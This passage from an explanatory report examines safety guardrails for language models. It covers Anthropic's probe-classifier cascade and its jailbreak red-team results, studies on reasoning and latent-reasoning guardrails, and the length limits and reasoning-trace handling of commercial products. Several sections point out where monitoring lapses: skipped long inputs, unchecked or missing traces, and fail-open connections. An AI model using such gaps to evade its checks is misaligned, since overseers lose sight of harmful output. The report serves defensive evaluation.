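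The probe calculates a score at each token from the activations in all layers of the guarded model. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this takes about 377,000 calculations per token for a probe on Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

Two changes to the training made the probe more accurate. It averages its scores over 16 consecutive tokens, much as the selected Gemini probe does over runs of 10. It also learns mainly from the tokens with the highest scores. A token with average score $\bar{z}_t$ gets the weight

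$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar{z}_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly training concentrates on high scores. The weights address a problem with labels that cover a whole exchange. Suppose a harmful and a harmless conversation begin with the same greeting. Ordinary training would push the probe to rate the greeting as 50 percent likely to be harmful. With these weights, a low score on the greeting has almost no effect on training, so the probe can treat the greeting as harmless and wait for the harmful part.

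If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The system then combines both scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

For example, a probe score of +2 and a classifier score of −3 give −0.25, so a strongly negative classifier score can outweigh a moderately suspicious probe score. Combining them helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. In tests on stored attacks, the combination missed fewer attacks than either one alone, and fewer than a pair of ordinary classifiers.

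### The average cost of a cascade

If the cheap check costs $c_1$ per exchange, the expensive check costs $c_2$, and the cheap check escalates a share $e$ of exchanges, the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

In the cascade without a probe, the small classifier cost about a third as much as the large one and escalated about 10 percent of traffic:

$$C = 0.333\,c_2 + 0.10\,c_2 = 0.433\,c_2$$

The small classifier therefore accounted for 77 percent of the total compute, so lowering the escalation rate further would have saved little. The probe uses almost no compute and escalates about 5.5 percent, so the average falls to about $0.055\,c_2$. By this calculation, the version with the probe should reduce compute by a factor of 7.9, and Cunningham and colleagues report a factor of about 8.

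The formula assumes that escalated exchanges are as long as the others. If their average length is $L_e$ and the average for all exchanges is $L$, the cost becomes

$$C = c_1 + e\,\frac{L_e}{L}\,c_2$$

If the 5.5 percent of exchanges that the probe escalates are four times as long as average, the classifier processes 22 percent of all tokens and the cascade costs four times as much. The escalated exchanges could easily be longer than average, since one of the Gemini probes flagged 82 percent of ordinary long prompts. Cunningham and colleagues cut the exchanges in their stored attack tests to 20,000 tokens, so those tests do not show how well the probe works on much longer exchanges.

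A cascade also reduces the average compute per exchange more than it reduces the longest wait, because most exchanges need only the probe, but an escalated one has to wait for the classifier too.

### Refusals and red-team results

Anthropic paid people to look for ways past each version, a practice called red-teaming. The testers tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions and its answers met at least half as many grading criteria as an unguarded model's answers.

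| Version | Computing cost, previous version = 100 | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Live traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Previous version | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade without a probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

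The savings are large, but not all of them come from the cascade design. A newer, better optimised large classifier cut the cost to a third before Anthropic put a cheaper check in front of it.

The security results are less certain because the counts are small. If the previous version and the cascade with a probe were equally strong and attempts were independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large in the probe's favour about 15 percent of the time. The versions also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards during the programme.

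Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, attacks that work on most questions in a subject. Four attacks on the previous version produced answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, after an average of 27 hours' work. One attack on the exchange classifier did the same, after 100 hours. Nobody in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade without a probe, but expert testers outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the cascade with a probe and found none.

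Cunningham and colleagues measured the refusal rate for the cascade with a probe on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, starting on 1 December 2025. They used a shadow deployment, in which the system gave verdicts on live traffic without acting on them. At a rate of 0.05 percent, it would refuse 500 queries per million. Most of the refusals were probably false alarms, since real requests for help with such weapons are rare, but they do not report how many were correct.

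Published figures for this work differ because they describe different versions and use different baselines. The conference poster abstract for *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives a 5.4-fold saving and a refusal rate of 0.036 percent for the cascade without a probe. The abstract in the published proceedings and the full paper by Cunningham and colleagues give a 40-fold saving and a refusal rate of 0.05 percent for the cascade with a probe. Both of these savings are relative to the exchange classifier.

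Anthropic's own summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, instead measures cost relative to running the guarded model. By that measure, the cascade with a probe adds about 1 percent on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, while the original classifiers added 23.7 percent. The summary also reports an 87 percent drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent. But the drop is only about a third from the previous version in the table, which had a rate of 0.073 percent, and the two intermediate versions had even lower rates.

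Anthropic's probe does not enforce the insurer's own rules, but the insurer could build a similar cascade from a small text guardrail and a judge. If the guardrail costs a third as much as the judge, the cascade saves money only if it sends less than two-thirds of the traffic to the judge.

### Should the guardrail itself reason?

Guardrails that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict take longer on each check. GuardReasoner is one example, trained on about 127,000 labelled conversations with written reasoning.

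In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with and without reasoning on the same labelled data. They tested the resulting models on standard safety benchmarks and on custom policies, such as a ban on tax advice or permission for graphic descriptions in a film script.

| Version | F1, standard benchmarks | F1, custom policies |
|---|---:|---:|
| No reasoning | 83.2 | 84.5 |
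| Full reasoning | 84.1 | 87.8 |
| One sentence of reasoning | 84.1 | 85.4 |
| Trained in both modes, reasoning off | 84.7 | 85.5 |
| Trained in both modes, reasoning on | 84.6 | 86.8 |

Full reasoning added less than 1 point on standard benchmarks and 3.3 points on custom policies. The version trained in both modes did as well on standard benchmarks with its reasoning switched off, so much of the benefit there may come from training on explanations rather than writing them for every check. Written reasoning is more likely to be worth the extra time and expense for an unusual rule, such as the insurer's ban on sending health details to contractors.

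Full reasoning averaged about 300 tokens and increased the time per check by 171 percent. A single sentence of reasoning averaged 15 tokens and increased the time by 35 percent.

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) argues that guardrails may not need reasoning. Na trained Llama 3.2 1B on the GuardReasoner data, once with the reasoning and once with only the labels. The model's average F1 score was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. LeanGuard, a classifier with 395 million parameters that gives its verdict in a single pass, scored 82.90. The released GuardReasoner-1B scored 82.05 with about 100 times the compute.

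Both studies find little or no benefit from reasoning on standard benchmarks, so they agree more than their conclusions suggest. Sreedhar and colleagues found the larger gain on custom policies, which Na did not test, though Na expects reasoning to help with rules that involve several steps. Na's comparison also used a much smaller model, which may be less able to reason.

LeanGuard has a clearer advantage when the deployer can tolerate few false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, it caught 44.8 percent of harmful items, compared with 10.1 percent for the reasoning guardrail. After reasoning through a case, a guardrail tends to assign its verdict a probability close to 0 or 1, so a stricter threshold cannot easily separate strong cases from weak ones. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) also finds that reasoning can improve overall accuracy while lowering recall at strict thresholds. A service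 that checks millions of harmless traces needs a low false-alarm rate, but at 1 percent LeanGuard still missed more than half of the harmful items.

None of this settles how to check an 8,000-token trace. LeanGuard matched GuardReasoner-1B while reading at most 512 tokens, but Na attributes this partly to benchmarks whose inputs are short or have the decisive content early. Reasoning guardrails have had mixed results on longer inputs. On reasoning traces, Li and colleagues found that GuardReasoner-8B averaged an F1 of 80.6, while their much smaller ReasoningShield-1B averaged 87.5. Both models reason before giving a verdict, so the gap is more likely due to training on traces than to reasoning.

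### No new information, but perhaps more computation

Na also gives a theoretical argument. Let $X$ be the text under review, $Y$ its correct label and $R$ the guardrail's reasoning. The guardrail generates $R$ from $X$ alone, so once $X$ is known, $R$ provides no further information about $Y$:

$$I(Y;R \mid X) = 0$$

This is correct, but reasoning could still be useful. The numbers in 3,847 × 6,291 already determine the answer, so writing out the steps adds no information, but most people need the steps to find it. A guardrail might likewise need several steps to work out that a name on one page and a diagnosis on another break a privacy rule. Na acknowledges that reasoning could make a decision easier to compute, but uses measurements to argue that it usually doesn't.

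When Na had the guardrail regenerate its reasoning several times and took the majority verdict, the verdict changed for only 5.08 percent of inputs. This is weak evidence that the reasoning doesn't affect the verdict, because sound reasoning would also reach the same verdict each time. Na also estimated the verdict from the guardrail's internal state early in its reasoning and again at the end. The average confidence that the text was harmful was about 0.67 both times, which is better evidence that the verdict was largely settled before the guardrail wrote its explanation.

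Comparing the same model with and without reasoning provides even stronger evidence, because it measures whether reasoning makes the guardrail more accurate. The comparison supports Na's conclusion for short, familiar moderation tasks, but not for rules that require connecting facts that are far apart.

### Reasoning without writing it out

Writing out reasoning is slow, so a guardrail that benefits from extra computation can do it internally. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) describe one such guardrail, CoLaGuard, in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*. They first trained a model to write its reasoning, then gradually replaced the written steps with latent steps, in which the model feeds its internal state back as input instead of producing a word. The finished guardrail takes six latent steps before giving its verdict.

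On one graphics processor, the 8-billion-parameter version took 342 milliseconds per check, 12.9 times faster than GuardReasoner-8B, which took 4,408. Their F1 scores were almost identical, at 83.78 and 83.77. Llama Guard 3, which does not reason, took 111 milliseconds but scored 75.55. The comparison used a version of GuardReasoner without its final stage of training.

Sai and colleagues then ran CoLaGuard with fewer latent steps than the six it was trained to use. F1 rose from 80.92 with no steps to 82.31 with two, 82.43 with four and 83.78 with six. The text under review was the same each time, so the extra steps added no information, which supports the view that more computation improves accuracy. However, removing steps may have lowered accuracy simply because the model wasn't trained to run with fewer.

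*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents a guardrail called LR-Guard. It learns from a slower model that writes the best case for a prompt being safe, the best case for it being unsafe, and a comparison of the two. LR-Guard replaces this text with 32 special tokens and processes them in a single pass, instead of taking latent steps one after another.

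| Model and output | One prompt at a time | Batches of 50, time per prompt |
|---|---:|---:|
| Slower model with written reasoning | 9.82 seconds | 0.66 seconds |
| LR-Guard, verdict and unsafe phrases | 0.51 seconds | 0.06 seconds |
| LR-Guard with reconstructed reasoning | 2.80 seconds | 0.15 seconds |

LR-Guard was 19.4 times faster than the slower model on single prompts and 10.9 times faster in batches. It also scored higher in six of nine comparisons across training and test data. Batching uses the hardware more efficiently, but 50 prompts at 0.66 seconds each still take about 33 seconds. A deployer with a customer waiting should measure how long a single request takes, as well as the average time per request in a batch.

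LR-Guard can reconstruct the reasoning text when a reviewer asks for it, so the insurer would pay only for the explanations that reviewers request. But the reconstruction imitates the slower model's text, so it may not reflect why LR-Guard reached its verdict. Islam and colleagues tested only the classification of prompts, not of responses or long traces. Replacing an existing guardrail with either one would be a component change.

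### When the model keeps reasoning

A faster check does not help if the model being guarded keeps reasoning without reaching an answer. At 100 tokens per second, a response at GPT-6 Astra's limit of 128,000 output tokens would take more than 21 minutes. The deployer pays for all those tokens, and enough such requests could leave other customers waiting. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, calls this kind of risk unbounded consumption.

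The simplest protection is a limit on output tokens, which only requires changing a setting. If the limit is too low, the model may use all its tokens on reasoning and stop before writing an answer, and the insurer still pays for the response. A limit on each response also doesn't cap the total used by an agent that makes many calls. At 25,000 tokens per call, a 400-call session could use 10 million tokens. The insurer therefore also needs a limit for the whole session, with a way to save completed work and ask the claims handler whether to continue.

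Guardrails also need limits on how much they reason, but cutting one off partway through its explanation may leave it without a verdict. Training it to keep its explanation to one sentence, as Sreedhar and colleagues did, or giving it a fixed number of latent reasoning steps makes its compute use more predictable.

The insurer also has to decide what happens when a check times out. If the application lets the text through, a slow guardrail provides no protection, but blocking the text means a guardrail failure can stop the whole service. The choice can depend on the action. The application could use a smaller guardrail when the check on a policy question times out, but if the check on closing claim 6204 does, the claim should stay open until a working check or the handler approves the closure.

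## What have guardrail products changed so far?

Few deployers build their own guardrails. The insurer would more likely use a product from a software company or its cloud provider, so what it can inspect depends on how that product handles long text and reasoning traces. The makers' documentation is good evidence of how much text a check accepts and where the check runs in an application, but only tests can show whether it catches harmful text.

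### NeMo Guardrails and the reasoning trace

NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's open-source library for adding checks to an application. The deployer lists the checks in a configuration file, and the library runs them on the model's input and output.

In version 0.16, according to NVIDIA's *Configuration Guide*, reasoning traces and the tags around them could set off output checks on safe responses. NVIDIA offered two settings to deal with this:

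| Remove the trace | Apply output checks to the trace | What the output checks read |
|---|---|---|
| Yes (default) | No (default) | The answer only |
| No | No | The trace and the answer |
| Either | Yes | The trace and the answer |

The settings in the second row could mislead deployers, because output checks still ran on the trace when a deployer turned off trace removal but left the other setting at "no".

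The default avoided these false alarms by leaving the trace unchecked, but it did not hide the trace from users. NVIDIA noted that its Nemotron models would still return the trace if a request enabled detailed thinking. A customer could then read thousands of tokens that had not gone through any output check.

Version 0.18 dropped the removal setting. As NVIDIA's *Guardrailing Bot Reasoning Content* explains, the library now extracts the trace and stores it in the variable `bot_thinking`, which output checks can read. The deployer can use the variable in a Python function, a judge's prompt, or a short rule written in Colang, NeMo's scripting language. The document's October 2026 edition describes the same design, which still works only with the older Colang 1.0.

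To have a judge read the trace, the insurer would:

1. name the reasoning model and a second model to act as judge;
2. switch on the library's existing output check;
3. add the trace to the judge's prompt, beside the answer;
4. write the policy that the judge applies.

NVIDIA's sample policy for the last step covers only the message to the user, which must not be explicit, abusive or otherwise harmful. The judge then decides whether to block "the message", so it could follow the policy correctly and still pass a safe answer that came after a dangerous trace. If the insurer wants a verdict on the trace, it has to write rules for traces, including who may receive them.

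The other examples need even more work. One Python function blocks the answer if the trace contains "proprietary information", "trade secret" or "confidential data". It would pass a trace containing "She had hip surgery in March" and block one containing "The survey contains confidential data, so I'll leave it out." NVIDIA says the examples teach the method and are not ready for production. They all block the answer when they flag a trace, rather than removing the offending passage from it.

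### When there is no trace to check

NVIDIA tells deployers to check that a reasoning trace exists before using it, because some models do not provide one. When there is no trace, the function in NVIDIA's Python example approves the response. In the judge example, the prompt then omits the reasoning section, so the judge sees only the answer.

This keeps the application running, but a check on the trace then approves everything from a hosted model whose provider withholds the trace. Reversing the rule would block every answer from that model. The insurer should at least record each missing trace, or it may look back on months of approvals and conclude that the reasoning was clean when the check never ran. NVIDIA's guide does not distinguish a raw trace from a provider's summary, so the insurer would have to inspect the variable to see which one it contains.

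### A guardrail served with a 4,096-token limit

Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B is an open-weight guardrail that can reason before giving a verdict. NVIDIA lists its maximum length as 128,000 tokens, but the commands in NVIDIA's *Deploy Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B* set a limit of 4,096.

The instructions and the list of 22 harm categories use about 400 tokens, and the tutorial allows another 400 for the guardrail's output. That leaves about 3,300 tokens, or eight pages, for the customer's message and the answer. The prompt template does not include the reasoning trace.

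The insurer can raise the limit with one setting if its hardware has enough memory. This would fix truncation, but probably not dilution. In tests by Chen and colleagues, NemotronReasoning-4B, apparently the same model, lost most of its recall on unsafe content when inputs were long.

The tutorial also shows how to write a custom parser, the code that reads the guardrail's verdict. If the sample parser cannot find a verdict, it returns "safe". Copying this line would be risky for long documents, because some guardrails produce more unreadable output on them.

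### Limits in four products

AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes how the service checks the input and then the response, which it can block or mask for sensitive information. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* lists a default limit of 10,000 characters per text check, about six pages, with instructions to split longer texts. Google Cloud's Model Armor, which screens prompts and responses, has a separate limit for each filter.

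The table adds the Nemotron guardrail. The dates show when each statement appeared in the documentation or was still current there.

| Product | Maximum text per check | Beyond the maximum | Are reasoning blocks checked? | Is streamed text held? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Not stated (October 2026) | Not stated (October 2026) | Not stated (October 2026) | Yes, by default (January 2026) |
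| Azure AI Content Safety | 10,000 characters (December 2025) | The caller splits the text (December 2025) | Not stated in the input requirements (December 2025) | Not stated in the input requirements (December 2025) |
| Google Model Armor | 65,536 tokens for most filters, 130,000 for sensitive data (November 2026) | Reports a match if it finds one, otherwise "skipped" (November 2026) | Not stated (October 2026) | Has a buffered and a real-time mode; not stated whether the second holds text (November 2026) |
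| Nemotron 4B | 128,000 tokens, or 4,096 as the tutorial sets it up (October 2026) | Not stated (October 2026) | Not with the supplied template (October 2026) | Not stated (October 2026) |

"Not stated" leaves open what the product does, so the insurer would have to test it or ask the vendor. For example, AWS's *ReasoningContentBlock* states that Bedrock returns reasoning in its own block, as readable text or in a form that the model's provider has encrypted. AWS's *GuardrailContentBlock* lists only text and images as content that a guardrail can evaluate. The insurer can't tell from these two documents whether a guardrail attached to a model call evaluates the reasoning block.

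The insurer can work around this by sending readable reasoning to Bedrock's standalone check as ordinary text. AWS requires the application to label each submission as input or output, so the insurer would have to label the reasoning as output. Another Bedrock interface accepts messages labelled by who produced them. AWS's *GuardrailChecksContentBlock* sets no maximum length for its text field, though a quota could still limit it.

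According to Microsoft's *Prompt Shields*, the part of Azure AI Content Safety that looks for attempts to manipulate a model returned an error above 10,000 characters in 2024. With an error, the deployer at least knows that the check did not run. AISIX, a gateway between applications and models, avoids the error by splitting text automatically. It checks the pieces one after another, with a time limit for each call but none for the whole text, according to its documentation page *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*. A full 922,000-token input to GPT-6 Astra would need 369 calls, which would take more than a minute at an assumed 0.2 seconds per call.

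Whether users see text before a check finishes depends on the application as well as the guardrail. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026) says that in Bedrock's default mode, the guardrail checks one or more chunks before sending them on. AWS also offers an asynchronous mode, so the insurer should confirm which it uses. For gateways that use Model Armor, Bifrost's *Google Model Armor* describes holding the whole response until it is complete, while Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor* says unsafe text may appear briefly before the gateway stops the stream.

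### How Model Armor adapted to longer text

Model Armor's filter for prompt injection and similar attacks has the best-documented history. Its input limit rose from 2,000 tokens in May 2025 to 10,000 in July 2025 and 65,536 in August 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*. Even the latest limit is only about 7 percent of the longest input that GPT-6 Astra accepts.

Google also changed how Model Armor handles text over the limit. In June 2025, Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* said that detection became less accurate for such text and that the service returned no error, so a deployer could not tell a full check from a partial one. The filter now reports a match if it finds one, and otherwise reports that it skipped detection. This helps only if the insurer's software treats "skipped" differently from "no match".

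Since July 2026, Model Armor has also offered streaming checks for general use, with no token limit in real-time mode. Google does not say how much earlier text the filter considers when it assesses a new piece, and a service that accepts streams of any length can still check only a small part at a time.

Other developers have made smaller changes. *July 16, 2025*, a changelog for Arthur's Shield product (Tatsumi, 2025), reports a new way of splitting text for one classifier and an increase in another's limit from 1,200 to 8,000 tokens. Customers running the software on their own machines had to raise that limit themselves. Drupal's *Sensitive Content Stream Filter* hides marked sections of a response, such as reasoning, from the reader as the text arrives. This prevents more harm than NVIDIA's old setting, which hid the reasoning trace from the guardrail.

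### One application under two products

Suppose the insurer's assistant reads a 100-page claim file, writes an 8,000-token reasoning trace and gives a 500-token answer. At 400 tokens per page and four characters per token, the file has 160,000 characters. The insurer can read the trace because it runs the model itself.

| Text | Azure AI Content Safety | Google Model Armor |
|---|---|---|
| 100-page file | 16 checks, after the application splits it | 1 check |
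| The same file at 200 pages | 32 checks | "Skipped" unless a filter finds a match; 2 checks if the application splits it |
| Answer | 1 check | 1 check |
| Reasoning trace, if the application submits it | 4 checks | 1 check |
| Reasoning trace, if it does not | None | None documented |

Model Armor's single check looks more convenient, but Azure's lower limit forces the insurer to split the text, which dilutes the threat less. The 100-word threat makes up about 5 percent of a 10,000-character piece in Azure, compared with about 0.3 percent of the text in Model Armor's check. However, every extra piece is another chance for a false alarm.

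Model Armor has an advantage with the Reyes file, because a single check can read both the name on page 2 and the diagnosis on page 70. That gives it a chance to connect them, but Google does not claim that any of its filters would. The length limits alone don't show which product would protect the insurer better.

What gets screened also depends on how the insurer connects to the guardrail. If the claim file is a PDF, the insurer can call Model Armor directly to extract and screen its text. The built-in connection to Google's Gemini models does not support documents, according to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*. That connection also lets requests through unscreened if Model Armor is unavailable. AISIX instead blocks the request by default when the Azure check fails.

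If a hosted model returns only an encrypted reasoning block, sending that block to Model Armor would not help. The October 2026 edition of Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* says the service does not decode encrypted text. Model Armor also checks each prompt and response separately, without the conversation history, so it could not compare the closure of claim 6204 at step 400 with the handler's instruction at step 3.

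### New places to check an agent

Google has made a larger change for agents. Its Agent Gateway controls the connections between an agent, its users and outside systems. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Agent Gateway*, the gateway can send four kinds of traffic to Model Armor: a user's request, the agent's reply, the agent's request to an outside system and that system's response. The insurer could therefore screen the surveyor's report before the agent reads it, if a tool returns the report as text.

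Coverage depends on how the insurer built the agent. Model Armor checks traffic between users and the agent only if the agent was built with Google's development kit, and then only for one type of call. It doesn't check this traffic for agents built with LangChain, a popular alternative. The gateway supports certain standard connections between the agent and outside systems. Document files again need a separate check.

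### The size of each change

A product update that takes its maker a lot of work can be a small project for the insurer. The project sizes below apply to a deployer that already uses the product.

| Documented change | Size |
|---|---|
| NeMo 0.16: remove the trace before output checks | Setting |
| NeMo 0.18: add the trace to an existing judge's prompt | Setting |
| NeMo 0.18: write a separate check for the trace | Structural, although the library supplies access to the trace |
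| Nemotron: raise the 4,096-token limit | Setting |
| Azure: split long text | Setting if a gateway does it, otherwise extra code around the same check |
| Model Armor: raise the limit to 65,536 tokens | Component, made by Google |
| Model Armor: check text as it streams | Structural |
| Model Armor: check traffic at Agent Gateway | Structural |
| Arthur Shield: new splitting method and longer limit | Component, plus a setting for some customers |
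| Drupal: hide reasoning in the stream | Structural |

The Model Armor limit is the least certain entry because Google does not say whether it replaced the filter or only reconfigured it. Google did announce a new filter model in May 2026, in separate release notes.

### An accepted length is not a detection rate

Google's new limit exceeds the longest inputs in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, on which open guardrails missed most unsafe samples. Model Armor may do better or worse than those guardrails, but its release notes include no recall figure at 65,536 tokens. The notes also list several improvements in accuracy and false-alarm rates but don't quantify them.

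To find out, the insurer could insert known threats and privacy breaches at different places in its own claim files, using files of several lengths, and run them through the whole application. It would also need harmless files and traces to measure false alarms. It should count every result, including skipped checks, errors and empty traces, because an ordinary accuracy score could leave these out.

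The insurer would have to repeat the test when the product changes. AWS updates the models behind Bedrock Guardrails automatically and recommends continued testing. Google lets customers choose a filter version, but in September 2026 it automatically moved those who chose "Stable" to version 3 in most regions. In most regions, customers who stayed on version 1 or 2 to keep their test results valid can use those versions until 17 December, when Google plans to retire both.
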